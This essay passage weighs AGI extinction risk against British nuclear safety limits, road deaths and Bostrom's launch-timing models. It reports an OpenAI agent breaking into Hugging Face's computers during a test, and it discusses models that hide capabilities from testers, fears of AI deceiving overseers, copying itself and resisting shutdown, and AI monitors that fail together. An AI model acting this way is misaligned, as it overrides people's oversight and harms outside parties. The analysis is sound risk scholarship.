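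In a simplified example from HSE, the main pumps that supply water to a reactor's boilers fail once in 100 years. The reactor should then shut down, but the shutdown system fails once in 100,000 attempts. Multiplying the two gives a 1 in 10 million chance each year that both fail, which is about as high as HSE's working rule allows for any one sequence.

If the reactor does shut down, its fuel still gives off heat, and an emergency pump has to supply the water. Suppose this pump fails once in 1,000 attempts. The sequence then has a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000, which is a hundred times too high. Adding a second, identical pump helps less if some failures have a shared cause, such as a power cut. Two independent pumps would both fail only once in a million attempts, but if a tenth of the failures are shared, both pumps fail once in 10,000 attempts. The sequence then has a yearly chance of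 1 in a million, still ten times too high. HSE's assessors might therefore ask for one electric pump and one driven by steam.

Human error is harder to include in a risk estimate. Analysts have good data on slips, such as pressing the wrong button, but much less on operators who misunderstand what the reactor is doing and switch off several safety systems at once. HSE thought such factors would raise the chance of a large release less than tenfold. It also warned against taking a figure like 1 in a million literally, since it means that an accident is far less likely than the dangers people know from experience.

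### Three accidents

The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which Norman Rasmussen led for the NRC, estimated that an American reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. The world's power reactors have now run for about 20,000 years in total. Three major accidents have badly damaged five cores: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. These accidents allow a rough test of such estimates, with Fukushima counted as one accident because one tsunami caused it. If accidents happen independently and λ is the number expected, the chance of three or more is 1 − e^(−λ)(1 + λ + λ²/2).

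| Assumed rate of core damage per reactor-year | Accidents expected in 20,000 reactor-years | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 32% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 1 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 | 0.1% |

The NRC uses the first rate as the benchmark in applying its safety goals, and the record is compatible with it. Rasmussen's estimate looks somewhat optimistic, though his team studied two American designs, not reactors like the one at Chernobyl. The reactors built so far have almost certainly not been as safe as the rate in the last row would require. Newer ones may be that safe, but they haven't run long enough for anyone to check.

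At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, which would otherwise have saved the core. The containment building held, and researchers have not confidently linked any deaths to the accident.

The operators at Chernobyl had disabled several safety devices to carry out a test. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months, and a group of UN agencies and governments estimated in 2005 that up to 4,000 of the most exposed people would eventually die from the radiation. Estimates that cover the rest of Europe are several times higher.

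At Fukushima, an earthquake cut off the power supply and a tsunami flooded most of the emergency generators. This was the kind of shared cause that disables the identical pumps in the example above. In 1992, HSE had mentioned "a massive inrush of seas" as an event so unlikely that it seemed unreasonable to make every plant prove it could cope. But the danger at Fukushima was foreseeable. The plant's owner had calculated in 2008 that waves there could exceed 15 metres, and had not yet raised the defences.

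In each accident, several protections failed together. An assessment can account for this only if the analysts think of the common cause and give it a realistic probability.

### The four features at a power station

People who live near a reactor do not endanger it in return, so the risk is not reciprocal in Fletcher's sense. The risk is partly reciprocal between countries that both have reactors, such as Britain and France. But Austrians voted in 1978 not to open their only nuclear power station, and Chernobyl's fallout still reached them.

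The official limits offer little protection to people across a border. ONR counts only deaths in the United Kingdom toward its limit on large accidents. HSE left French reactors out of its 1992 calculations, although accidents at some of them could affect southern England. Two neighbouring countries can therefore each meet their own targets without either adding up the full risk to people near the border.

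The risk to each person is very small, and nuclear power passes this test more clearly than driving does. But people have less chance to get away from the risk. Moving house reduces the danger from a nearby station, but fallout from Chernobyl set off alarms at a Swedish power station more than 1,000 kilometres away and led British officials to restrict the sale of sheep from some upland farms until 2012. Leaving after an accident can also be deadly. More than 2,000 people from Fukushima prefecture died from the effects of evacuation and displacement, while the Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation.

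The benefits of a nuclear power station are spread widely, and the people who live near it share them because they use the same electricity supply as everyone else. They are better off than the neighbours of Hansson's factory, who never use its product, but they bear more risk than distant customers for the same electricity.

Nuclear power can also save lives by replacing coal power. *Electricity Generation and Health* (Markandya and Wilkinson, 2007) estimated that coal power in Europe caused about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, nearly all from air pollution, and that nuclear power caused fewer than 0.1. At that rate, a large coal station that generates 8 terawatt-hours a year would kill about 200 people a year. When Germany closed reactors after Fukushima, fossil-fuel plants replaced most of their output. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis et al., 2022)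 estimated that the phase-out caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year.

A reactor may lower the risk of death for someone who would otherwise live near a coal station, so this argument does not require trading one person's life for another's convenience. But the argument depends on what would replace the reactor. Wind and solar power also cause very few deaths, so where they could supply the same electricity reliably and affordably, the neighbours could object to the reactor on Cai's principle that people may reject a risk if a similar benefit is available more safely.

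Nuclear power is therefore a precedent for imposing a risk that people do not share equally and cannot fully escape. But regulators allow it only if the operator can show with good evidence that the risk is very small.

### Numerical limits for AI

Before anyone built a power reactor, physicists considered a limit on the risk of killing everyone. Some of those working on the first atomic bomb wondered whether it might set fire to the atmosphere. As Häggström recounts, three of them concluded in a report that this was very unlikely but that further work was "highly desirable". The first bomb test went ahead in July 1945. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, said in an interview published in 1959 that he would have stopped the work if the chance of such a fire had been more than about three in a million.

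Max Tegmark and three of his students want AI companies to make a similar calculation. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), they call the probability that people lose control of advanced AI the "Compton constant". They also used four games to measure how well weaker AI systems could supervise stronger ones. When the stronger system had a large advantage, the supervisor succeeded about 52% of the time in the game where it did best and less than 14% in the others. These results imply failure rates of a sort, but the games are much simpler than supervising a real AGI would be.

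*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, 2024) proposed a more cautious use of risk thresholds, which limit the probability of a given amount of harm, such as the chance that criminals use a model to cause a certain sum in economic damage. Companies have mostly used capability thresholds, which require more safeguards once a model can do something dangerous. OpenAI's first safety framework, for example, graded models from low to critical risk in areas such as cybersecurity and autonomy. The paper argued that risk thresholds were better in principle, but that estimates of AI risk were too unreliable for deciding whether to release a model. It recommended using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on capability thresholds for decisions. It also argued that regulators, not companies, should ultimately decide how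 much risk is too much.

Later work has tried to improve the estimates. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), by Siméon Campos and colleagues, recommends that a company first state how much risk it will tolerate, preferably as a probability of a given harm, and then work out which test results would require which safeguards to stay within that level. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues, borrows more directly from nuclear engineering. Assessors work through a list of hazards, trace how each could lead to harm in society, and estimate how likely and severe the harm would be.

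ONR's limit on large accidents gives numbers for both the harm and its probability. California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026, gives a number only for the harm. It requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. It calls such a risk "foreseeable and material" but sets no probability, such as 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000, above which the risk is too high.

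### What a reactor operator can show

Häggström thinks AI developers should have to show before release that the risk is small, as reactor operators must. Operators can support their estimates with records of how often pumps, valves and generators have failed elsewhere. Developers have no comparable records for AI systems that try to escape human control, and they cannot predict what a model will do from the failure rates of its parts.

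Testing the whole system is the obvious alternative. If a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 tests, and showing that it is below 1 in 10 million takes about 30 million. Popular AI models handle more requests than that in a day, but the calculation works only if the tests resemble the situations that matter, and a model that has behaved well in ordinary work may never have had a real opportunity to take control. Häggström adds that testers cannot try every situation the model will encounter after release.

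Unlike a reactor, a capable model might also recognise a test and hide what it can do. Häggström considers such testing circular, because the results are trustworthy only if the model is not inclined to deceive the testers, which is part of what they are trying to find out. Nuclear regulators have a similar problem with saboteurs. ONR does not use its numerical framework for security, because an "intelligent adversary" plans deliberately and so has no failure rate that anyone can estimate.

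Physics also limits how bad a reactor accident can be. HSE explains that a power reactor cannot explode like an atomic bomb, because the heat would scatter the fuel and stop the reaction. Developers know of no similar limit on the harm an AI system more capable than people could cause.

Even ordinary software is too complex to test fully, so in 1992 Britain's Health and Safety Executive would not accept a claim that a computer system failed less than about once in 10,000 attempts. It therefore required a simpler, conventionally wired backup that could shut down the reactor by itself. AI developers often use other AI models to watch for dangerous behaviour. But just as one power cut can stop two identical pumps, two models that learned from similar data may both miss the same problem.

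## AGI development: who bears the risk, how large it is and whether anyone can leave

A handful of companies are trying to build AGI, and if they lost control of it, everyone would be in danger, including billions of people who have never dealt with them. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, called it unprecedented for companies to build something so risky for profit with almost no government oversight. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already signed a statement that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Some governments have since begun to regulate these companies, but a few people are still creating a risk that everyone else bears.

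### The developers' own exposure

Fletcher's test compares the danger that two people pose to each other. It doesn't count the danger they pose to themselves, so it leaves out the risk that the people who build AGI create for themselves, even though they would die in an extinction too.

Suppose a tenant keeps dynamite in the basement of a block of flats and sleeps directly above it. He is at least as likely to die as anyone else in the building. But his neighbours keep no dynamite, so they don't put him in comparable danger, and his death in an explosion would not make up for theirs. If every tenant kept dynamite, each would accept the risk from the others in return for being free to impose the same risk on them. In this building, only one tenant has that freedom, and only he can end the danger by getting rid of the dynamite.

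An AI company's chief executive shares the risk of extinction, which gives him a reason to be careful, much as passengers may take comfort from having the pilot on board. His reason is weaker than the pilot's because each company can expect its rivals to carry on without it. Suppose one company could lower the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points if it stopped. By carrying on, its chief executive accepts an extra 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, perhaps in exchange for a fortune and a place in history, and plenty of people would take that bet. But the same decision adds 8.2 million expected deaths across the world's population of 8.2 billion. People who think the danger is small are also the most likely to start such a company, so fear for their own lives will not restrain them much.

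AI developers pose roughly reciprocal risks to one another, because any of the leading companies might build a system that kills the others' staff. They resemble Fletcher's two careful pilots, who owe each other nothing if they collide but owe compensation to a householder harmed on the ground.

Customers arguably help create the danger by paying for AI products, but one person's subscription adds almost nothing to the risk, and people who never subscribe add nothing. Airline passengers also pay for their flights, but that gives the airline no defence against claims from people hit by its wreckage.

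### Today's models and the systems to come

In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He had previously worked at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was right. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Hubinger's personal estimate that AI has a more than 10% chance of killing all humans within the next decade. Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

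He also called the risk from existing models "low", according to ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026). This is consistent with his larger figure, which is mostly about systems that nobody has built yet.

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reached a similar conclusion in March, when it judged the catastrophic risk from misalignment in Claude Opus 4.6 very low but not negligible. In August, Anthropic raised its own rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

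METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models as of July was probably low. The reviewers thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing.

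Nobody would license a reactor to run because it was safe without fuel. If today's models are safe because they can't do enough to cause a catastrophe, the companies are spending heavily to remove the main protection by making models more capable. They may already have partly removed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more of the company's private data and again rated the catastrophic risk from the July models as low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

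Some sceptics think the protection will last longer. *Will AI Harm Us?* (Skorburg, 2026) argues that AI agents are too unreliable to take over for now. Waymo's driverless taxis, Skorburg notes, had to become reliable on easy suburban roads before going anywhere else, whereas AI companies released agents that could do a great deal but did much of it unreliably. Skorburg expects agents to become reliable eventually, but worries more about how people will reorganise work around AI than about a rebellion.

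Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, also doubts the forecasts about future systems. He thinks the probability of complete extinction is too low to be worth discussing. He expects the gains from AI improving itself to shrink, not accelerate as those who fear extinction often predict, because people still have to build models and allocate resources, and because AI's abilities are uneven. He does take seriously the chance that AI could help cause biological disasters or attacks on critical infrastructure. The security experts in Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* likewise think the incidents so far call for tighter oversight but not panic.

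### Comparing the estimates with roads and reactors

Other prominent people in the field have given figures similar to Hubinger's. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, has put the chance of extinction from AI at 10–20%, and that Elon Musk has put it as high as 20%. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes short of extinction. These are personal judgements, and critics say they have no sound basis.

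Other groups have given much lower numbers. *The Case FOR AI Existential Risk* lists a survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 5% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment in the next hundred years. It also reports that superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. They made that forecast in 2022, before OpenAI released GPT-4, and may well give a different answer now.

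Comparing these estimates with the British limits for industrial plants requires converting the estimates to yearly risks. If the total chance over *n* years is *P* and the risk is the same every year, the yearly chance is 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n). For a 10% chance over ten years, that gives 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05% a year.

| Estimate | Average chance per year | Compared with the limit for the public, 1 in 10,000 | Compared with the benchmark for new nuclear stations, 1 in 100,000 |
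|---|---|---|---|
| 10% in ten years | 1 in 95 | 105 times as high | 1,050 times as high |
| 5% in a hundred years | 1 in 1,950 | 5 times as high | 51 times as high |
| 0.38% from 2022 to 2100 | 1 in 20,500 | half as high | 5 times as high |

Hubinger expects most of the risk to come from future systems, so his estimate probably implies a lower yearly risk now and a higher one later.

At 10%, a decade of AI development would be about twelve times as dangerous as a lifetime of American traffic. If Hubinger's estimate is ten times too high, the yearly risk is still about 1 in 1,000, which HSE treats as the most that a worker in a dangerous industry should face. His estimate would have to be about a hundred times too high for the risk to meet HSE's limit for the public. The superforecasters' figure meets that limit, so someone who accepts their figure can reasonably say that AGI passes the loosest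 British test of individual risk, though it fails the stricter one for a new nuclear station.

Limits on individual risk don't account for how many people would die together. The British benchmark for large accidents does, and allows an accident that kills 50 people no more than once in 5,000 years. Scaled in proportion to 8.2 billion deaths, it would allow human extinction no more than once in 820 billion years, about sixty times the age of the universe. Nobody designed the benchmark for this purpose, and no company could demonstrate such a low risk, but even the superforecasters' estimate is about 40 million times higher than the scaled limit.

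Häggström runs into a related difficulty when he asks whether a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would be acceptable for a single new model. With eight billion people alive, that risk amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for one product. He does not treat the calculation as decisive, though, because it multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous loss. Blaise Pascal used the same kind of reasoning to argue that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it rational to believe in God, and philosophers still disagree about what is wrong with it. This is a good reason to be wary of the calculation at one in a million, but a much weaker one at 1% or 10%, since people act on chances of that size when they buy insurance or agree to surgery.

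### The same number of deaths, separately or together

A 1% chance of killing all 8.2 billion people amounts to 82 million expected deaths. Road crashes kill 1.16 million people a year, according to WHO's latest figure, and at that rate would take about 71 years to kill as many. Someone who cares only about the expected number of deaths should regard the 1% chance as equally bad as those 71 years of road deaths.

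Suppose each person alive has a 1% chance of dying. If each person's risk is independent of everyone else's, the number of deaths will almost certainly fall between 81.96 million and 82.04 million, and there is practically no chance that everyone dies. If the risk instead comes from a single event that would kill everybody, there is a 99% chance that nobody dies and a 1% chance that everyone does.

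Some people might prefer the single event. If each member of a family of four faces a separate 1% risk of death, there is a 3.9% chance that at least one of them dies, and the others will probably have to live without them. With the single event, the chance that the family loses anyone is 1%, and nobody would be left to grieve. The single event also treats people equally, since everyone lives or dies together.

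But when people die in separate road accidents, the survivors can act to prevent more deaths, as legislators did by introducing driving tests and vehicle standards. They would have many chances to do this over 71 years, so the eventual toll might be far below 82 million. AGI developers can also learn from failures that fall short of catastrophe, but nobody would be left to learn from an extinction.

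Extinction would also destroy things that individual deaths leave in place. When a teacher dies in a crash, her pupils remember what she taught them, and her children can still grow up. Derek Parfit made a similar point in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought it was between the two wars, because the 1% who survived the first could rebuild civilisation and have descendants for a very long time.

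Häggström reports an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future. On that figure, a 1% chance of extinction means an expected loss of 100 trillion future lives. Counting people who may never exist as victims is controversial, and Häggström now sees no need to argue about people a million years from now when AI threatens everyone alive today.

The contractualist theories that can justify driving have trouble explaining why a joint risk of death is worse than separate risks of the same size. On Frick's ex ante view, each person complains about their own chance of death, which is 1% whether or not everyone else would die too. On the ex post view, the foreseeable victims of traffic have a strong complaint, but a 1% risk of extinction will probably kill no one. It would be odd if that made risking extinction easier to justify than driving. A contractualist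 could avoid this by letting people complain about losing everything they hoped would outlast them, such as their children, their country or their life's work. Extinction would destroy all of these, which a single road death seldom does.

People can object to a risk as large as the one Hubinger describes without any of this, because a 10% chance of dying within ten years gives each person a serious complaint, whatever happens to everyone else.

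### Nowhere to move to

Someone afraid of a chemical works can move a few kilometres away, and moving farther usually reduces the danger from a reactor. Distance does not help much against an AI system that can copy itself to computers around the world. Axios lists such self-copying among people's fears about highly autonomous systems, along with deceiving their overseers and resisting shutdown. The article also describes how AI could make it easier for people to design biological weapons, and an epidemic can spread to places where few people own computers.

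The inhabitants of North Sentinel Island in the Indian Ocean are about as isolated from the AI industry as anyone can be. They reject contact with outsiders, and Indian law forbids people to approach them. They would probably survive many disasters that cut off the world's electricity or trade, since they depend on neither. But an event that killed all humans would kill them too, and if an AI system took permanent control of the planet, they could keep their island only as long as the system left them alone.

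People who decline to use AI avoid some harms, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot or emotional dependence on one, but they are still exposed to systems that other people build and run, including AGI. Similarly, people who refuse to fly can still be hit by a falling aircraft. In July 2026, during an OpenAI test, an OpenAI agent broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which was not taking part in the test.

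People exposed to AGI have nowhere to go to escape the risk. In this respect they are worse off than the man in Hume's example, who was carried aboard a ship asleep and could leave the captain's authority by jumping into the sea, though it would kill him. People at Bhopal and Fukushima had somewhere else to go and fled after the accidents, though doing so caused them great hardship.

A country can't easily escape the risk either. Austrians voted against opening a nuclear power station, but fallout from Chernobyl still reached them. A country that banned AGI development would likewise still be exposed to the risk from companies building it in the United States and China, where its citizens have no vote.

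Governments could still prevent the danger by acting together. Aguirre proposes legal caps on the computing power companies may use to train and run AI systems. Only a few companies make the specialised chips, so governments could track the chips and build some of the limits into the hardware. He also says that large majorities of the public want slower, more careful development. Caps would give people a collective way out, but nobody else can opt out alone until the few governments that control the chips and the leading developers agree to cooperate.

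### The bomb test of July 1945

Häggström cites the first atomic bomb test, code-named Trinity, as one precedent for risking everything on the planet. Some physicists had feared it might ignite the atmosphere.

Edward Teller suggested at a meeting in Berkeley in the summer of 1942 that the heat of an atomic bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The energy they released might then heat the surrounding air enough for more nuclei to fuse. Hans Bethe checked the idea and soon concluded that it was extremely unlikely. Electrons in hot air radiate energy away, so fusion can spread only if it releases energy faster than the air loses it.

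Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react at such temperatures, so they assumed a very high rate. Even then, energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature they considered. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but warned that the argument was complex and had no satisfactory basis in experiments. The paper is dated August 1946, thirteen months after the test, so the people who went ahead with the test had to rely on earlier versions of the work.

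We now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, but physicists from the same laboratory later badly underestimated the power of another bomb. They expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb, which the United States tested in 1954, to explode with the force of about 6 million tons of TNT. It reached 15 million because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord compares the two calculations to show how risky it was to stake humanity's future on the first.

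The Trinity test lacked the same three features that AGI development lacks. The physicists watching would have died with everyone else, but other people were not putting them at similar risk. Nobody could have escaped a burning atmosphere, and almost nobody had a chance to object because the project was secret. Compton's limit of about three in a million is small beside current estimates for AI, such as Hubinger's 10%, which is more than 30,000 times as high. But with about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, even Compton's limit allowed some 7,000 expected deaths.

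The bomb project also began as a race. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Germany would build the bomb first, but Germany surrendered two months before the test. Joseph Rotblat had left the project in late 1944, after learning that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, but nearly all the other scientists stayed.

Häggström sees a similar pattern in OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI concluded in its technical report that the model was "probably not yet capable of" copying itself and gathering resources without human help, and released it even though the company also called for more research to characterise the risks fully. GPT-4 did not escape, and in hindsight hardly anyone thinks it could have. But the physicists of 1945 had an argument about energy that covered every temperature they could think of, while developers have no equation that sets a limit on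 what a more capable model might do.

### Carlsmith on private companies

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimates a double-digit percentage chance that the technology AI companies are building will destroy humanity's future. He thinks no private company should be able to expose everyone alive to such a danger, and he supports efforts to ensure that none can. Ideally, no single government or international project would be able to do so either, though he is less sure that this is feasible.

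He also thinks nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. In the best plan he knows, developers either get lucky and find that the problem is easier than it looks, or get AI systems to solve it for them. Those AI systems might be flawed or work against their developers, and people would find it increasingly hard to check the systems' work. Researchers also cannot learn by trial and error from the failures that matter most.

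Carlsmith nevertheless joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character and values of its Claude models. He thought he might do more good there than anywhere else. He also judged, without much confidence, that the world is better off with Anthropic than without it. A leading company can do safety research on the most capable models, show the public how they misbehave and push for regulation. He said working there might still be right even if Anthropic did more harm than good overall, as long as his own work helped.

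His decision makes sense if one separates what the rules should allow from what one company should do while the rules allow everyone to continue. Suppose the risk of extinction would be 1% if no company tried to build superintelligence and 20% if three careful companies did. If any one of the three withdrew, less careful rivals would take its place and the risk would rise to 21%. Each company could then truthfully say that its presence made everyone on Earth safer. But together the three would have raised the risk from 1% to 20%, and everyone would be better off under a rule that stopped every company.

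The argument depends on the 21% figure, which a company has a strong incentive to believe. If the company's withdrawal would slow the race and lower the risk to 19%, the argument fails. Carlsmith admits that Anthropic may make the race worse and that he is less sure than he'd like to be that it does more good than harm. He also says that his salary, company shares and like-minded colleagues could distort his judgement. One reader replied that his post read like a full justification for not working at Anthropic, and suggested he work for an international treaty instead.

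Coxon, by contrast, resigned. Stanciuc reports that Coxon thought his colleagues' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not dismiss it as fake. They could see the dangers and kept going because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Coxon thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

An AI company under pressure from its rivals has a weaker excuse than Fletcher's cab driver with a gunman beside him. It chose to enter the race, and withdrawing would cost its owners money but would not put them in immediate danger. Carlsmith does not think Anthropic should shut down on its own now, partly because some of its competitors seem determined to continue whatever anyone else does. But he thinks a time may come when it should drop out, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

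## AGI development: whether the benefits repay the risk

People sometimes accept a large risk because the alternative is worse. Someone who expects to die of heart failure within months without surgery may agree to an operation that could kill them. If AGI could help everyone as much as the operation could help this patient, people might have good reason to accept a risk that no regulator would allow at a power station. On this argument, AGI development has the fourth feature, because the people exposed to its risks also benefit from it.

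*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) gives the most detailed version of the argument. Bostrom's earlier writing did much to persuade people that AI could cause human extinction, and he hasn't withdrawn the warning. But he thinks it is wrong to compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, because the players would live if they put the gun down, whereas everyone now alive will eventually die unless medicine changes radically. About 170,000 people die every day. A superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure diseases and reverse ageing. Bostrom asks how much risk of extinction would be worth taking for that, counting only the lives of people who already exist.

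### Forty years against 1,400

The simplest version of the model compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. The average person alive has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, Bostrom assumes that everyone's yearly chance of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, and stays there. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy whenever

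(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

This result depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. If AGI added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%, and if it added one year, 2.4%.

The result also assumes that a year of life in the thirtieth century is worth as much as next year. Bostrom tries a discount rate of 3%, so that each year counts for about 3% less than the one before. Forty expected years are then worth about 18 undiscounted ones, and 1,400 are worth about 33. The longer life is now worth less than twice as much as the one people already have, instead of 35 times as much, and the highest acceptable risk drops from 97% to 44%.

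People may also value extra years less the more they have. Few would stake their lives on a coin toss that might double the time they have left. Bostrom models this with a curve from health economics on which doubling a lifespan makes it about 1.67 times as good. Someone whose preferences fit that curve would refuse the coin toss but, if they didn't discount future years, would still accept a 93% risk of death for a chance at 1,400 years of life.

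### When to launch

Developers could also launch AGI later. Safety research might lower the risk in the meantime, but some people will die before the launch. Bostrom's next model assumes that in each year of delay, one person in 40 dies and research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk.

Suppose the risk is 50% today and research removes a tenth of it each year. Launching now gives each person a 50% chance of reaching the long life. After a year's wait, the risk is 45% and each person has a 97.5% chance of still being alive, so their chance of reaching the long life is 0.975 × 0.55, or 53.6%, and they should wait. If the risk has fallen to 10%, they should launch, because launching gives them a 90% chance and waiting another year gives them 0.975 × 0.91, or 88.7%.

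Bostrom's formula implies that waiting stops being worthwhile when the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk (0.105 for a tenth a year). In this example p* is 18.6%, and research takes 9.4 years to get there. The average person can then expect about 910 more years of life, compared with 700 from an immediate launch and 40 without AGI.

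Some of Bostrom's other results follow.

| Risk today | Share of risk removed each year | Best delay, no discounting | Best delay, 3% discounting | Best delay, 3% discounting and life after AGI twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 7 months | 8 months | None |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | None |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 50% | 1% | None | 29 years | None |
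| 50% | 0% | None | Never launch | None |
| 95% | 10% | 15.5 years | 17.4 years | 12.8 years |

Slow safety progress can be a reason to launch AGI sooner, because waiting then does little to reduce the risk. In most of these cases the best delay is under twenty years, but it can be centuries when the risk is very high, progress is very slow and people discount the future.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once developers have a finished AGI to study. In one scenario AGI already exists, and research removes 70% of the risk a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year and 5% a year or less after that. Whether the risk starts at 20% or 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years, which is when the fast progress ends. By then a 20% risk has fallen to about 10% and a 50% risk to about 26%, and launching is the best choice in the model despite the remaining risk. If AGI is still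 five years away and the risk is 20%, the best plan in the model is what Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means building AGI immediately if possible and then pausing for the same 1.3 years.

The advice to pause before using AGI is much harder to follow than the advice to build it quickly. A company would have to leave a working AGI unused for more than a year, but Bostrom estimates the leading developer's advantage over its rivals at only a few months. If companies hurry to AGI and then can't pause, people face the extra risk without the safety research that was supposed to justify it. Bostrom also worries about badly designed pauses, since a ban could move the work to less careful countries or to the military, or let chips and algorithms improve until AI advances explosively once the ban ends. He says his models don't support any particular policy by themselves.

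### What a delay costs

Carlsmith does not think the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence currently justify the risk. He thinks this is probably true even for an entirely selfish person, who would do better if developers waited at least a few years and learned more about safety. Bostrom's own model supports this in the 50% example, where the 9.4-year delay adds about 210 years to the average person's life expectancy.

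Bostrom's figures probably make waiting look more harmful than it is. His model has 2.5% of people dying each year before the launch, but 170,000 deaths a day is 62 million a year, or about 0.76% of the world's population. The two figures differ because the model spreads deaths evenly over time, while most real deaths come late in life. For people now alive, a rate of about 1% is more realistic over the next decade, because they will be getting older. If the starting risk is 20% and research removes a tenth of the risk each year, using the 1% rate in the formula raises the best delay from eight months to more than eight years. Developers should then launch when the risk has fallen to 8%, not 19%.

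The best date also depends heavily on age. Bostrom discusses this without giving figures, but his formula gives rough ones. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, then without discounting, someone who expects to live another 10 years should want a launch in about four months, when the risk is still 48%. Someone who expects to live another 60 years should want to wait nearly 13 years, until the risk is 13%. Even this understates how long young people can reasonably wait, because a healthy 20-year-old has only about a 1% chance of dying in the next ten years, and in that time the risk from AGI would fall from 50% to 17%.

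Bostrom accepts that people's interests conflict over when to launch AGI. He argues that if society gives priority to those who are worst off, it should launch sooner, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. He disagrees with the objection that a person of 80, unlike a child, has already had a full life, because he thinks it confuses old age with the pain and loneliness that often come with it now. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

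Even if that is right, a launch date that suits the 80-year-old patient exposes the child to several times the risk that would be best for the child. Frick's defence of risky practices requires an option that gives every person better prospects than every alternative. An early launch might be better for everybody than never launching, but no single date is best for both the patient and the child.

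### Other ways to live longer

The surgery comparison assumes that the patient has no safer treatment. Bostrom recognises that a breakthrough against ageing could come from ordinary medicine or from AI that falls short of AGI. He thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for AGI if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, which matters because on Cai's principle a safer treatment would give people grounds to reject the risk from AGI.

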